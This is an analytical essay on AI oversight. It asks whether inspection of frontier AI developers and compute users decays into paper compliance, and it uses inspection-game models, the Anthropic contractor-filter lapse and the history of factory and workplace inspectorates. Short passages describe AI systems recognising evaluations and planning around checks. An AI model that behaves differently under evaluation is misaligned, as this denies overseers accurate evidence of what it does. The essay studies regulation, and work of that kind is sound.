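# Do inspection regimes for AI developers and compute users degrade into paper compliance?

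## What does it mean for AI inspection to exist only on paper?

An inspection regime is the set of rules, people, powers and penalties that an outside body uses to check whether an organisation does what it is required to do. Aviation, banking, food and nuclear power have had such regimes for decades. Governments are now building them for the companies that train the most capable AI models, and for the firms that buy, host or rent AI chips in large numbers. A regime can have all its parts and still change little. Under paper compliance, the company writes the documents, the inspector receives them, and work goes on as before. It is too early to tell whether AI inspection will end up this way, since California's law on advanced models, one of the first of its kind, took effect only in January 2026.

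A safety document can be complete even when the practice it describes has a large gap. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long report on the risks of its systems. The section on biological and chemical weapons described the company's classifiers, filters that read a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block dangerous answers. It also listed the users exempted from them: a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. Anthropic concluded that its models added a "very low but not negligible" amount of catastrophic risk in this area.

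Anthropic published the correction in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. There were five times as many contractors as life sciences exemptions, but the February list omitted them because Anthropic had not thought of the platforms as a source of risk. The company found no clear misuse, but it raised its February risk rating from very low to low. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the length and scale of the lapse as much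 of a problem as the mistake itself.

The February report did get some outside scrutiny. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR was examining the section on AI research done by AI, and no section of the report would have revealed platforms that Anthropic had overlooked. Test questions sent from a contractor's account might have exposed the gap.

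### Kinds of checking, and who faces them

People who write about AI oversight often use terms for checking loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers usable definitions. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing a company says it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, for example by testing how much a model knows about virology. In an audit, which is broader, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

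The terms inspection and supervision come from public administration. An inspection is a first-hand look at premises, records or systems, usually by officials with legal powers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under EU law, authorities can arrive unannounced, enter business premises, demand documents and datasets and, under certain conditions, read source code. The EU's AI Office has similar powers over some makers of general-purpose models. Supervision also covers the time between inspections, as an authority follows a company for months or years, reads its reports, asks questions and orders changes.

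An evaluator could have thoroughly tested Anthropic's filters and correctly found them strong while 50,000 people used models without them. Only someone verifying the claim that the filters covered the company's traffic would have had reason to look at the contractor platforms.

Four kinds of organisation may face such checks. One is the frontier developer, which trains the most capable general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, California's law sets the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk, their safeguards, how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and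 how they handle risks from models they use in-house. An inspector could compare each description with training records, security settings, the minutes of release decisions and what staff report.

Chip buyers, data-centre operators and cloud customers are compute users, and much of the evidence about them is physical or commercial. For a chip buyer, the inspector checks whether the right chips are in the right place. US officials call a visit to a foreign buyer for this purpose an end-use check. At a data centre, the inspector would check the number and type of chips, the power they draw and the list of tenants. A cloud customer may never handle a chip, so the inspector would check the customer's identity and ownership, and records of how much computing the customer rented and for what.

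### Four outcomes

A rule that applies to any of these parties can have four outcomes. In real compliance, the company does what the rule is for, and a serious check would confirm it. In paper compliance, the required documents, audits or visits exist, but the company doesn't change its conduct and nobody seriously checks it. In absent enforcement, the rule is in force, but nobody checks for breaches or penalises them, even as a formality. In a concealed violation, the company knows it is breaking the rule and hides this from a check that might otherwise find it.

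The classic case of paper compliance comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document meant to argue from evidence that a system's risks are under control. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the original manufacturers wrote it for several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base took no part, and very few of them knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session when 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated.

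Haddon-Cave also found that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. He wanted to keep the documents, which he considered invaluable when people use them properly. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he recommended that the armed services write them in-house, keep them short, give front-line staff a major role and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

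The Anthropic lapse is the closest example of paper compliance, but an imperfect one. The company wrote its report under its own policy rather than at an inspector's demand, and it disclosed the fault itself.

Outsiders can struggle to tell real compliance from paper compliance or successful concealment, because a clean audit is equally consistent with all three. A record with no violations could also mean that the regulator never looked. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident in its compliance. Without a body that can inspect the company, the public has only the two parties' claims to go on.

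The remedies differ too. More inspectors would help where enforcement is absent, but if they only read files, they would add to paper compliance. Concealment calls for checks that assume bad faith. Brundage and colleagues sort AI audits into four levels of assurance and judge that the level at which an auditor could rule out serious deception is not yet feasible.

### Six stages from rule to changed conduct

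An inspection regime has to get through six stages before it corrects a breach, and it can fail at each.

1. The rule covers the right parties. A threshold set in training operations misses a developer who reaches dangerous capabilities by some other route, a prospect that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) takes seriously.
2. Someone looks. California's legislators left out the third-party audits of an earlier, vetoed bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported, so a developer can publish its framework without an outside auditor comparing it with practice.
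3. The look can find a breach. Anthropic's internal flag switched off logging, so an inspector who searched the safety logs would have found no trace of the unfiltered conversations.
4. The finding enters the record. A developer with influence over the scope and publication of an assessment can press the assessor to soften a bad result or leave it out.
5. A penalty or order follows. California's law allows up to $1 million per violation, but it gives private parties no right to sue, as the National Law Review notes, so a finding may lead nowhere if the state's attorney general does not act.
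6. The company corrects the fault. A company can pay a fine and carry on, much as the owners of the Nimrod's safety case left known risks open.

A breach leads to a corrected fault only if all six stages work, so weaknesses at each stage compound. If each stage works nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 53% of breaches (0.9^6) end in a corrected fault. If each works seven times in ten, about 12% do. Real stages are not independent, since a regulator with good staff will probably do well at several of them, and the calculation leaves out companies that comply because they expect an inspection. Even so, a heavy fine or a broad power of entry is, on its own, poor evidence that a regime works.

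When enforcement is absent, inspection usually fails because no one looks. Concealment makes it harder for inspectors to find anything. Paper compliance is harder to trace to a single stage, because a regime can fail at almost any point after the first visit and still produce complete records.

### AI companies compared with factories

AI is harder to inspect than a factory for several reasons, and the largest may be that regulators know much less than the companies they inspect. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to find out which systems a company uses only in-house, what those systems can do or how staff use them. The power to demand information helps little when a regulator does not know whom to ask. Members of the US Congress have had the same difficulty. After security incidents involving Anthropic's models, the company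 reviewed 141,006 model runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions the company had not fully answered, including which models and period the review covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

Officials in other fields routinely get confidential information. Drug makers admit inspectors to their plants, and tax authorities can demand a firm's accounts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) says AI differs because governments were still unsure whether and how to regulate it, whereas lawmakers in those fields had already decided what firms must do, and so what officials were entitled to see. It also warns that AI firms may have considerable room to manipulate what they share, as banks have gamed stress tests.

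AI systems also change faster than a production line. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can be accurate when issued but misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding and let it lapse when those conditions no longer hold. State laws set longer intervals. California requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and New York's disclosure statements come up for renewal every two years.

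Much of the evidence is secret, often for good reason, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. In its February report, Anthropic blacked out an entire subsection on safeguards, citing public safety. An inspector who saw such material might still be unable to tell the public why a company passed or failed.

The AI system under inspection may also react to the inspector. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) counts this among the ways frontier AI differs from everything earlier oversight dealt with, because the system can read the check and plan around it. Anthropic says one limitation of its August assessment is that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

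Other features favour the inspector. Few companies train frontier models, so a small team can know every one of them, which no restaurant or workplace inspectorate can do. Frontier training has also needed large stocks of specialised chips, which gives regulators a physical bottleneck. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they take up land and need heavy power connections and cooling, although seeing the building does not reveal what the chips are computing. These advantages could shrink. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* suggests that if progress comes to depend less on giant training runs, many more companies may compete at the frontier, using methods that are harder to predict.

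Digital work also leaves records that a factory does not. The safety logs for Anthropic's contractor platforms were missing, but the raw conversations had survived. Anthropic ran its model Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the affected period, according to The Next Web. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. No factory inspector can review eleven months of production this way, but the review relied on the company's own storage, model and staff, who read 92 transcripts from a period of 133 million exchanges.

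## How often, and how well, must an inspector look for a rule to deter?

Inspection can change what a company does even if the inspector never finds anything, as long as the company expects a breach to be discovered. The economist Becker (1974) set out the standard theory of this effect in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. A person commits an offence when the expected benefit is greater than what they could get by using the same time and money elsewhere. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier punishment lowers that benefit. Becker thought offenders differed from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives.

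In theory, a government with few inspectors can make up for them with larger fines, but this has practical limits. If offenders neither like nor dislike risk, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine deters them just as well and saves money on police and courts. The cheapest policy would then be a tiny inspectorate and an enormous fine. Becker himself noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict under such a policy. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998), a review of research on environmental enforcement, adds that inspectors sometimes accuse innocent firms, which makes draconian fines hard to defend, and that no firm can pay more than it owns. Some large companies have moved hazardous work into subsidiaries with few assets, which protects the parent company.

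### The inspection game

In Becker's model, an offender faces fixed odds of being caught, but an inspector chooses when to look, and a company can try to guess when that will be. Researchers began studying this contest in the 1960s to help with arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes its later use in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. The simplest version has one inspector, one company and one rule.

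Let b be the company's gain from an undetected breach, such as the money it saves by skipping a safety test. Let F be its net loss when the inspector catches it, after it has given up the gain and paid the penalty. The inspector visits with probability p, and a visit finds an existing breach with probability d. The chance that the inspector catches a given breach is p times d, or pd. On average, then, a breach earns the company

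(1 − pd)b − pdF

Compliance earns zero, so the company has no reason to breach once this sum falls to zero or below. That happens when

pd ≥ b/(b + F)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for arms-control treaties but states it as an upper limit on the probability that a violation goes undetected.

Suppose a breach gains the company 300 and getting caught costs it 900. To deter the breach, pd must reach 300/1,200, or 0.25. If a visit finds half of all breaches (d = 0.5), the inspector has to visit half the time. If a visit finds only a fifth of them (d = 0.2), even constant inspection isn't enough, because pd can't exceed 0.2.

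Better detection also does more here than a bigger penalty. Suppose pd is 0.125, half of what is needed. Doubling pd raises it to the required 0.25, while doubling F to 1,800 lowers the threshold only to about 0.143, so the company still breaches.

So far p has been fixed, but visits cost money, so the inspector wants to make as few as possible. If it always visited, the company would always comply and the visits would be wasted effort. If it never visited, the company would breach, and visits would be worthwhile again. So neither side can settle on one course of action. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, both randomise. The inspector visits just often enough to make the company indifferent between complying and breaching, and the company breaches just often enough to make the inspector indifferent about visiting.

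Avenhaus applies this to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger who thinks only about money is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and Munich's actual figures came close to that. In equilibrium the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check could begin.

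In equilibrium, raising the penalty F reduces inspections but not breaches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a visit costs the inspectorate 20 and catching a breach is worth 400 to it. With d at 0.5, a visit breaks even when the company breaches one time in ten, so that is the equilibrium breach rate, whatever the value of F. If the government doubles F from 900 to 1,800, the inspector can cut visits from 50% of the time to about 29%, and the company still breaches one time in ten. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which uses an inspection game to study the oversight of AI models, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also cites laboratory experiments that only partly support the paradox, because higher penalties reduced inspection but also reduced offending by more than the equilibrium predicts.

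An inspectorate can avoid the paradox by publicly committing to a random schedule whose odds outsiders can verify. In the model in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector visits no more often than without the commitment, but the company always complies while any visits remain, because it knows the inspector won't ease off in response to good behaviour.

Inspections stop deterring a company once it knows that none are left. The mathematician Melvin Dresher posed the original problem of spreading a few inspections over many periods. Suppose an inspector has one visit to use over four quarters, detection is perfect, and a company loses three times as much if caught as it gains from an undetected breach. Under the paper's formula, the inspector comes in the first quarter with probability 1/7. If the visit is still unused, the probability rises to 1/6 in the second quarter, 1/5 in the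 third and 1 in the fourth. The company complies until the visit and breaches afterwards if there is time. There is a 3 in 7 chance that the visit comes before the last quarter and leaves time for a breach. A rule of one audit a year has this weakness if companies know that the auditor will not come back.

### Why more visits can fail

In the example with a threshold of 0.25, the number of visits needed climbs steeply as detection gets worse:

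| Detection probability (d) | How often the inspector must visit |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% of the time |
| 0.8 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 83% |
| 0.25 | Always |
| 0.2 | No frequency is enough |

Below a certain quality of inspection, extra visits cost money without deterring anyone. This result assumes that a second visit would miss whatever the first one missed. If each visit had an independent chance of finding a breach, two visits with d at 0.2 would together find 36% of breaches, enough to deter the company in the example.

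Visits can be independent in this way when an auditor draws a new sample each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and finds a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits have a chance of about 69%. The book concludes that regulators need better detection or better targeting rather than more auditors, but its numbers alone don't show this. Enough auditors to cover 16 controls would raise the chance for one audit to 64%, while perfect detection on 8 controls would raise it only to 40%. The case for better detection depends on cost, because automated checks can improve detection very cheaply.

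But more frequent inspections don't help if the method can't detect the breach. An inspector could have searched Anthropic's safety logs every month and learned nothing about the contractor platforms.

The method of checking can greatly affect the chance of detecting a violation. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1990), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that emission monitors were ten times more likely than on-site inspections to detect air-quality violations. It is hard to make up for a tenfold difference by adding site visits.

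Companies can also lower d deliberately. Heyes describes American inspectors who had to start outside a plant's fence, where their instruments were less accurate, so firms could buy the surrounding land. Others could set up "sanitized areas", redundant equipment meant to look good to inspectors. If one discharge pipe breaks the rules, adding 20 clean ones makes it harder to find. In Heyes's model, frequent inspections give firms more reason to spend money on hiding violations instead of controlling pollution, so the best policy is to inspect less often and in more detail. An AI company could similarly keep one well-documented system for inspectors while doing riskier work elsewhere.

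### What happens when inspectors read only documents

Suppose the rule also requires documents, which cost 30 to write, and the inspector checks nothing else. The inspector visits half the time and always notices a missing file. With the same invented gain of 300 and loss of 900, a company that works safely and writes the documents loses 30. A company that does neither gains 300 half the time and loses 900 half the time, for an average loss of 300. A company that writes the documents but doesn't work safely gains 270 without risk, so this is the most profitable choice.

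If the inspector visits every time, a company with neither safe conduct nor documents loses 900, but one with only documents still makes 270. The extra visits therefore make paper compliance more attractive relative to open defiance, without improving safety. To get safe conduct, the inspector has to test the conduct itself. For those tests, pd must reach the same 0.25 as before, because the documents cost 30 whether they are true or false and so don't affect the choice between safe and unsafe conduct.

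They can still be useful if they raise d. If a company lists the users it exempts from a safety filter, an inspector can test the list by trying the filter from an account that is not on it. Heyes reports that self-reporting by polluters can greatly help enforcement, because an agency can use the reports to decide where to inspect, much as tax officials choose which returns to audit. But Livernois and McKenna, whose work Heyes reviews, showed that heavier penalties for pollution can increase pollution by weakening the incentive to report honestly.

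### Stretching a small inspectorate

Many firms comply even when the regulator is weak, though the simple model predicts that they won't. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described this pattern at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency seldom pursued the violations it found, and its penalties were small compared with the cost of compliance, but firms still complied much of the time.

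Some of the puzzle may come from bad measurement. Heyes points out that official figures count a firm as compliant unless the agency has established otherwise, so an agency that inspects less can report more compliance. Harrington's own explanation was that firms look ahead. An agency might sort firms into two groups, watching one lightly and the other closely, with heavy fines for the second. A firm caught cheating in the light group moves to the strict one and can return only after an inspection finds it complying. Firms in the strict group then have a reason to comply beyond avoiding the fine, because complying can get them back into the light group.

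Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea with 114 students. Participants in the light group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In one version, compliance cost 200 per round, more than the strict group's expected fine of 150, so someone who thought only about the current round would cheat. But strict-group participants who were inspected and found complying had a 90% chance of moving back to the light group, where the expected fine was only 10. Each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round. Under the model's formulas, a participant in the strict group can expect total costs of 1,500 from always cheating, but only about 877 from complying until moved back to the light group and then cheating.

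Over the long run, a participant who follows that plan complies in about 31% of rounds and is inspected in about 29% of all rounds. If the agency spread the same number of inspections evenly and charged everyone the higher fine, the expected fine would be about 88 per round, so nobody with a compliance cost of 200 would comply.

The drawback is that some firms do best by cheating whenever the agency is relaxed. In Harrington's model, firms with low compliance costs always comply and firms with very high costs never do, but those in between cheat in the "good" group and comply in the "bad" one. The students roughly followed this pattern, though less consistently than the theory predicts. In the version above, they complied 11% of the time in the light group and 63% in the strict one, compared with predicted rates of 0% and 100%.

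Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a variant of Harrington's scheme that saves the inspections used to catch cheats in the light group. The agency instead moves firms into the strict group at random and lets them leave only after an inspection finds them complying.

Two-group schemes seem better suited to compute users than to frontier developers. An agency overseeing hundreds of chip buyers could gain a lot by concentrating on some of them. Sorting only a few frontier developers into groups would help less, and having a group of companies that can get away with cheating is a bad idea if one breach could be catastrophic.

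### Where the assumptions break down

All these models take b as known, but an outside inspector can't easily estimate what an AI company gains by releasing a model a month early or skipping a round of tests. A small error in b can invalidate the calculation. If the gain in the first example is 2,700 instead of 300, the required pd rises from 0.25 to 0.75.

For a rule to deter, companies must also have a reasonable idea of how likely an inspection is. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) describes a firm that can't tell whether its inspector has the capacity to do the job, so it judges by whether audits happen. As an invented example, suppose an inspectorate with enough capacity has a 50% chance of auditing the firm each quarter, one without it has a 10% chance, and the firm starts out thinking it is equally likely to face either. After four quarters without an audit, the firm should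 be about 91% sure that its inspectorate lacks capacity. A new regulator that spends its first year hiring staff and writing guidance may therefore lose much of its deterrent effect before it starts auditing.

F is just as uncertain. The GAO report found that the EPA assessed no cash penalty in more than half of the significant-violator cases GAO examined. But a fine may be only a small part of the loss. One study that Heyes cites estimated that reputational damage made up 86% of the penalty for US environmental prosecutions. For an AI company whose customers care about safety, bad publicity could well hurt more than a fine, but only if the regulator can publish what it finds.

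The formula also assumes that a company loses its gain when it is caught, but often it won't. A developer that releases a model early may keep the customers it won, whatever the fine. The fine alone then has to outweigh the gain, and the condition becomes pd ≥ b divided by the fine. With a gain of 300 and a fine of 900, the required pd rises from a quarter to a third. When the gain is larger than the fine, even certain detection can't deter the breach. California's ceiling of $1 million per violation could leave a large developer in this position, unless lost reputation or an order to stop adds to the penalty.

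Avenhaus models inspections of nuclear and chemical plants in which the damage grows with the time before detection, so an earlier visit limits the loss. This analysis fits a company that has left a safeguard switched off for months, but not the theft or publication of model weights, which outsiders can copy in a day. Because that harm can't be undone, a check before release or before a security failure does far more good than a penalty afterwards.

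Finally, the models assume that companies weigh the risk of punishment when deciding whether to comply. *Motivating Management* (2005) reports that a firm's perception of legal risk shapes its behaviour much more than the actual risk does. It also describes a 1991 study of nursing homes in which Braithwaite and Makkai found almost no correlation between how well homes complied and how certain or severe their managers expected punishment to be. Anthropic's contractor lapse also fits the models poorly, because the company didn't know its filters were off. The threat of inspection might still have helped by giving the company more reason to look for such gaps.

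### Firms that would comply anyway

If fear of punishment explains so little of compliance, a regulator that relies on it alone may do damage. Responsive regulation starts from this concern. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) developed it in *Responsive Regulation* as an alternative to both pure deterrence and pure persuasion. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base and the harshest sanctions at the top. As Gezelius (2019) describes their strategy in *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, inspectors start with persuasion, stay gentle with a company that shows willingness to comply, and get tougher with one that doesn't. The aim is to avoid using force on people who are open to persuasion.

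Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that most taxpayers comply in response to persuasion and education if they see the authority as legitimate, although they know it can use coercion. Officials move up the enforcement pyramid to tougher measures when softer ones fail, and move back down once taxpayers cooperate again.

The argument applies especially to AI because inspectors depend so much on what companies tell them. If regulators imposed the maximum penalty after every disclosure like Anthropic's, other companies might look less hard for their own faults or keep quiet about them, just as heavier fines discourage honest reports in the pollution model. A lower penalty for faults that a company reports itself, and a much higher one for faults that it hides, would encourage companies to keep reporting and still deter violations.

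However, a regulator can't respond to bad behaviour it doesn't see. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, object that the pyramid and similar approaches offer little guidance on how to design inspections or detect non-compliance. A company with immaculate documents looks cooperative even if its conduct is unsafe, so a responsive inspector who reads only the documents will use the gentle measures at the bottom of the pyramid for years.

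## How have small, scattered inspectorates performed?

Britain tried two different kinds of factory inspector within about thirty years. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802, which covered cotton and other mills, told local magistrates to appoint two unpaid visitors a year who had no stake in the mills nearby. A visitor could enter a mill at any time, order sanitary improvements, and report in writing on whether the mill obeyed the law.

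Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* describes how the system declined. Many counties appointed visitors at first, but appointments became less common and the remaining visitors rarely reported. Mill-owners increasingly failed to register with the magistrates. Sir Robert Peel, the law's chief promoter, was one of the few who kept registering. A House of Lords committee documented all this in 1819. Another Act, in 1831, limited under-18s to 12 hours a day, but it had no enforcement procedures either, according to UK Parliament's history of the period.

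By 1833 Parliament accepted that mill-owners had evaded the laws, partly because no officers were specifically assigned to enforce them. It created four salaried inspectors for textile mills across the United Kingdom.

### Four inspectors and their assistants

The *Factories Act 1833*, reproduced by Education in the UK, gave the new inspectors strong powers on paper. They could enter any working mill by day or night, question people under oath, make binding rules and order owners to keep registers. They could also hear cases and convict owners themselves. The Act banned children under nine from all textile mills except silk and lace mills, and limited the hours of older children.

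Four inspectors couldn't visit every mill, so the Home Secretary could appoint superintendents to help them. The Act let the superintendents into a mill's schoolroom and counting-house but gave them no right to enter the rooms used for manufacturing, so they couldn't check the register of children by counting the children at the machines.

Leonard Horner, a geologist, was the best known of the four. His first district took in Scotland, Ireland and the far north of England. Cawood (2020) reports in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* that inspectors earned £1,000 a year but paid for their own travel and lodging, and had to fight even for stationery. In the early days they routinely stayed and dined with mill-owners and borrowed their carriages. Many workers concluded that the inspectors were on the owners' side.

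The superintendents were a bigger problem. Horner, who moved to Lancashire in 1836, had five of them by that December. One was slow to hand over the fines he had collected, and another appeared to be pocketing them. A third, transferred to Horner from a colleague's district, lost his post for taking money from mill-owners. The law created some of the temptation, because whoever decided a case could award half the fine to the person who had brought the case. In 1837 Horner forbade his superintendents to accept any share. In 1844 he persuaded the Home Secretary to pay their travel expenses. By 1847 the inspectorate cost £11,614 a year, more than twice its 1834 budget.

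### Certificates, registers and hidden children

Inspectors depended on certificates to check children's ages. A surgeon examined the child and certified that it had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a child of at least nine, so a surgeon could honestly certify a big eight-year-old. An inspector or magistrate then had to countersign the certificate within three months, but the Act didn't require them to see the child. According to Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors*, the certificates soon proved not to be keeping younger children out. By 1840 the inspectors controlled which doctors could issue certificates, and they later insisted on doctors whose independence they could trust.

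The mills kept their own registers of children and hours, but one clause of the Act relied less on paper. It made the owner liable if a child stayed in a room with machinery for more than nine hours in a day, even without proof that the child had been working. This made a breach easier to establish, although the inspector still had to find out when the child had arrived.

Owners also had warning. Horner wrote in 1838 that news of the inspectors' presence in a neighbourhood spread quickly and that guilty owners then did all they could to avoid detection. In 1849 one of his sub-inspectors, as the superintendents were by then called, visited the Bracewell brothers' mill at Earby and found nothing wrong. That night a worker sent an anonymous tip, which led him to under-age children hidden in the latrines. Cawood credits such tips with many of Horner's most spectacular cases. Horner had made a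 point of meeting workers' representatives, even though a Home Secretary warned the inspectors that contact with the workers' campaign committees would harm the public service.

### Courts that kept the fines low

Horner began in Lancashire by sending every manufacturer a circular about the law. He then inspected 596 mills in five weeks, about 17 a day, so most visits must have been short even with help from his superintendents. He still found enough breaches to start prosecutions against 114 owners, nearly one in five.

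The courts were less responsive. The Act set fines between £1 and £20, but a magistrate could go below £1, or drop the penalty, if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. An offender could be fined only once a day for each type of offence, so an owner who illegally employed 50 children might pay no more than one who illegally employed a single child.

Many magistrates were also manufacturers. In June 1837 Horner prosecuted Ashworth's of Bolton, reputedly a good employer, for numerous breaches. The owners sat alongside the four magistrates in court. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds, convicted on three others, and imposed the minimum fine of £3 in all, plus £2 11s in costs. Cawood calculates that it was cheaper to pay such sums and go on employing the children. Horner took the firm to court again in 1840 with a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted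 employing an under-age child. The magistrates acquitted the firm and fined the child's father £1.

Some cases ended before a conviction. An official list of prosecutions, partly reproduced by the National Archives, shows that William Kirk of Burnley paid a £3 fine for employing two young people without certificates. The prosecution withdrew one summons against him after he had paid the costs, "in consideration of the state of trade".

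The government didn't always back the inspectors either. In 1849 the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told Horner that it was "inexpedient" to prosecute owners for using young people in relays. Horner replied that relays defeated the main purpose of the law, and asked whether he was to stop interfering with them. Grey backed down and said he had no intention of limiting the inspectors' discretion.

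### Did enforcement become a formality?

Historians have disagreed about this record for decades. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued in the 1970s that factory crime became "conventionalized", meaning that breaches were so common among respectable employers that officials came to treat them as a normal part of business. Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn gave more weight to the inspectors' limited resources, arguing that it made sense for a tiny inspectorate to rely mainly on persuasion and prosecute only selected cases.

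A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that prosecutions under the early Factory Acts had been successful. Bartrip's *Success or failure* (1985) questioned that verdict, and Nardinelli's *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985) suggested an explanation for the success. Peacock responded in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985) by asking whether the two sides had a hidden consensus.

Conviction rates can't settle how well inspectorates performed, because inspectors chose which cases to bring. Suppose an inspector finds 100 breaches and the local magistrates would convict in only 30 of them. If he can mostly predict which ones, he might prosecute 40 and win 30. His conviction rate would be 75%, even though 70 breaches went unpunished. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. Horner complained in 1849 that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven prosecutions, which could mean that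 the courts were hostile or that he had deliberately brought difficult cases.

A fall in child labour wouldn't prove that the inspectors succeeded either. Nardinelli, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), attributes the decline to new technology, which reduced the demand for children's work, and to rising incomes, which reduced the supply.

Inspectors' performance probably varied by district. In Scotland, Horner's successor James Stuart preferred informal "remonstrances" to prosecution. He also lobbied Home Secretaries to reduce the penalties his colleagues had won, and publicly defended the use of child relays. Carson's description fits Stuart well, but it fits Lancashire less well, because Horner was willing to prosecute a well-regarded firm there whose head belonged to the same statistical society as he did. Cawood plainly admires Horner and relies heavily on his reports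 and letters, but the mill-owners' own behaviour is stronger evidence that he made a difference. In 1855 they formed an association, denounced his prosecutions as "highly disgraceful" and petitioned the government to remove him. The government refused, although it told Horner to moderate his reports.

Those reports may have mattered as much as the fines. The inspectors published them twice a year, newspapers across the country printed extracts, and supporters of stricter laws quoted them in Parliament. In 1840 a parliamentary committee publicly rebuked the Lancashire magistrates and asked for a rule to keep mill-owners from judging factory cases. Horner had few ways to make fines effective, but he could show Parliament where the law was failing, and he went on to draft the Factory Act of 1844.

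### One inspector for thousands of American workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) oversees most American workplaces together with state agencies. The AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of unions, counts their inspectors in its annual report on workplace deaths. According to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, the 2026 edition lists 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, or about one for every 7,300. At its current pace, federal OSHA would need 191 years to visit each of its workplaces once, up from 84 years in 1991.

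The unions want more inspectors, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*, which uses older figures, gives only about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million worksites, or one for roughly every 4,300.

If federal OSHA spread its visits evenly, each workplace would have about a 0.5% chance of being inspected in any year. The average federal penalty for a serious violation was $4,678 in fiscal 2025. Even if every visit found every violation, the expected fine for leaving a serious hazard in place would be about $24 a year, less than the cost of almost any safety measure.

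This overstates the weakness of the system, because inspectors don't choose sites evenly. A workplace where someone has died or complained is much more likely to get a visit than a quiet office. A typical workplace with no accident or complaint is still very unlikely to get a federal inspection in any given year, but employers also have to think about lawsuits, insurance and their own workers. The rate of deaths at work fell from 3.5 per 100,000 workers in 2023 to 3.3 in 2024, but so many things affect that rate that randomised inspections are a better test of whether inspectors make a difference.

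### Frequent inspection at Upper Big Branch

At the other extreme, US federal law requires inspectors to visit each underground coal mine several times a year. The Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia was under this regime when it exploded on 5 April 2010, killing 29 miners in the deadliest US coal mine disaster in 40 years. The AFL-CIO told Common Dreams that the Mine Safety and Health Administration no longer has enough staff to make the required visits.

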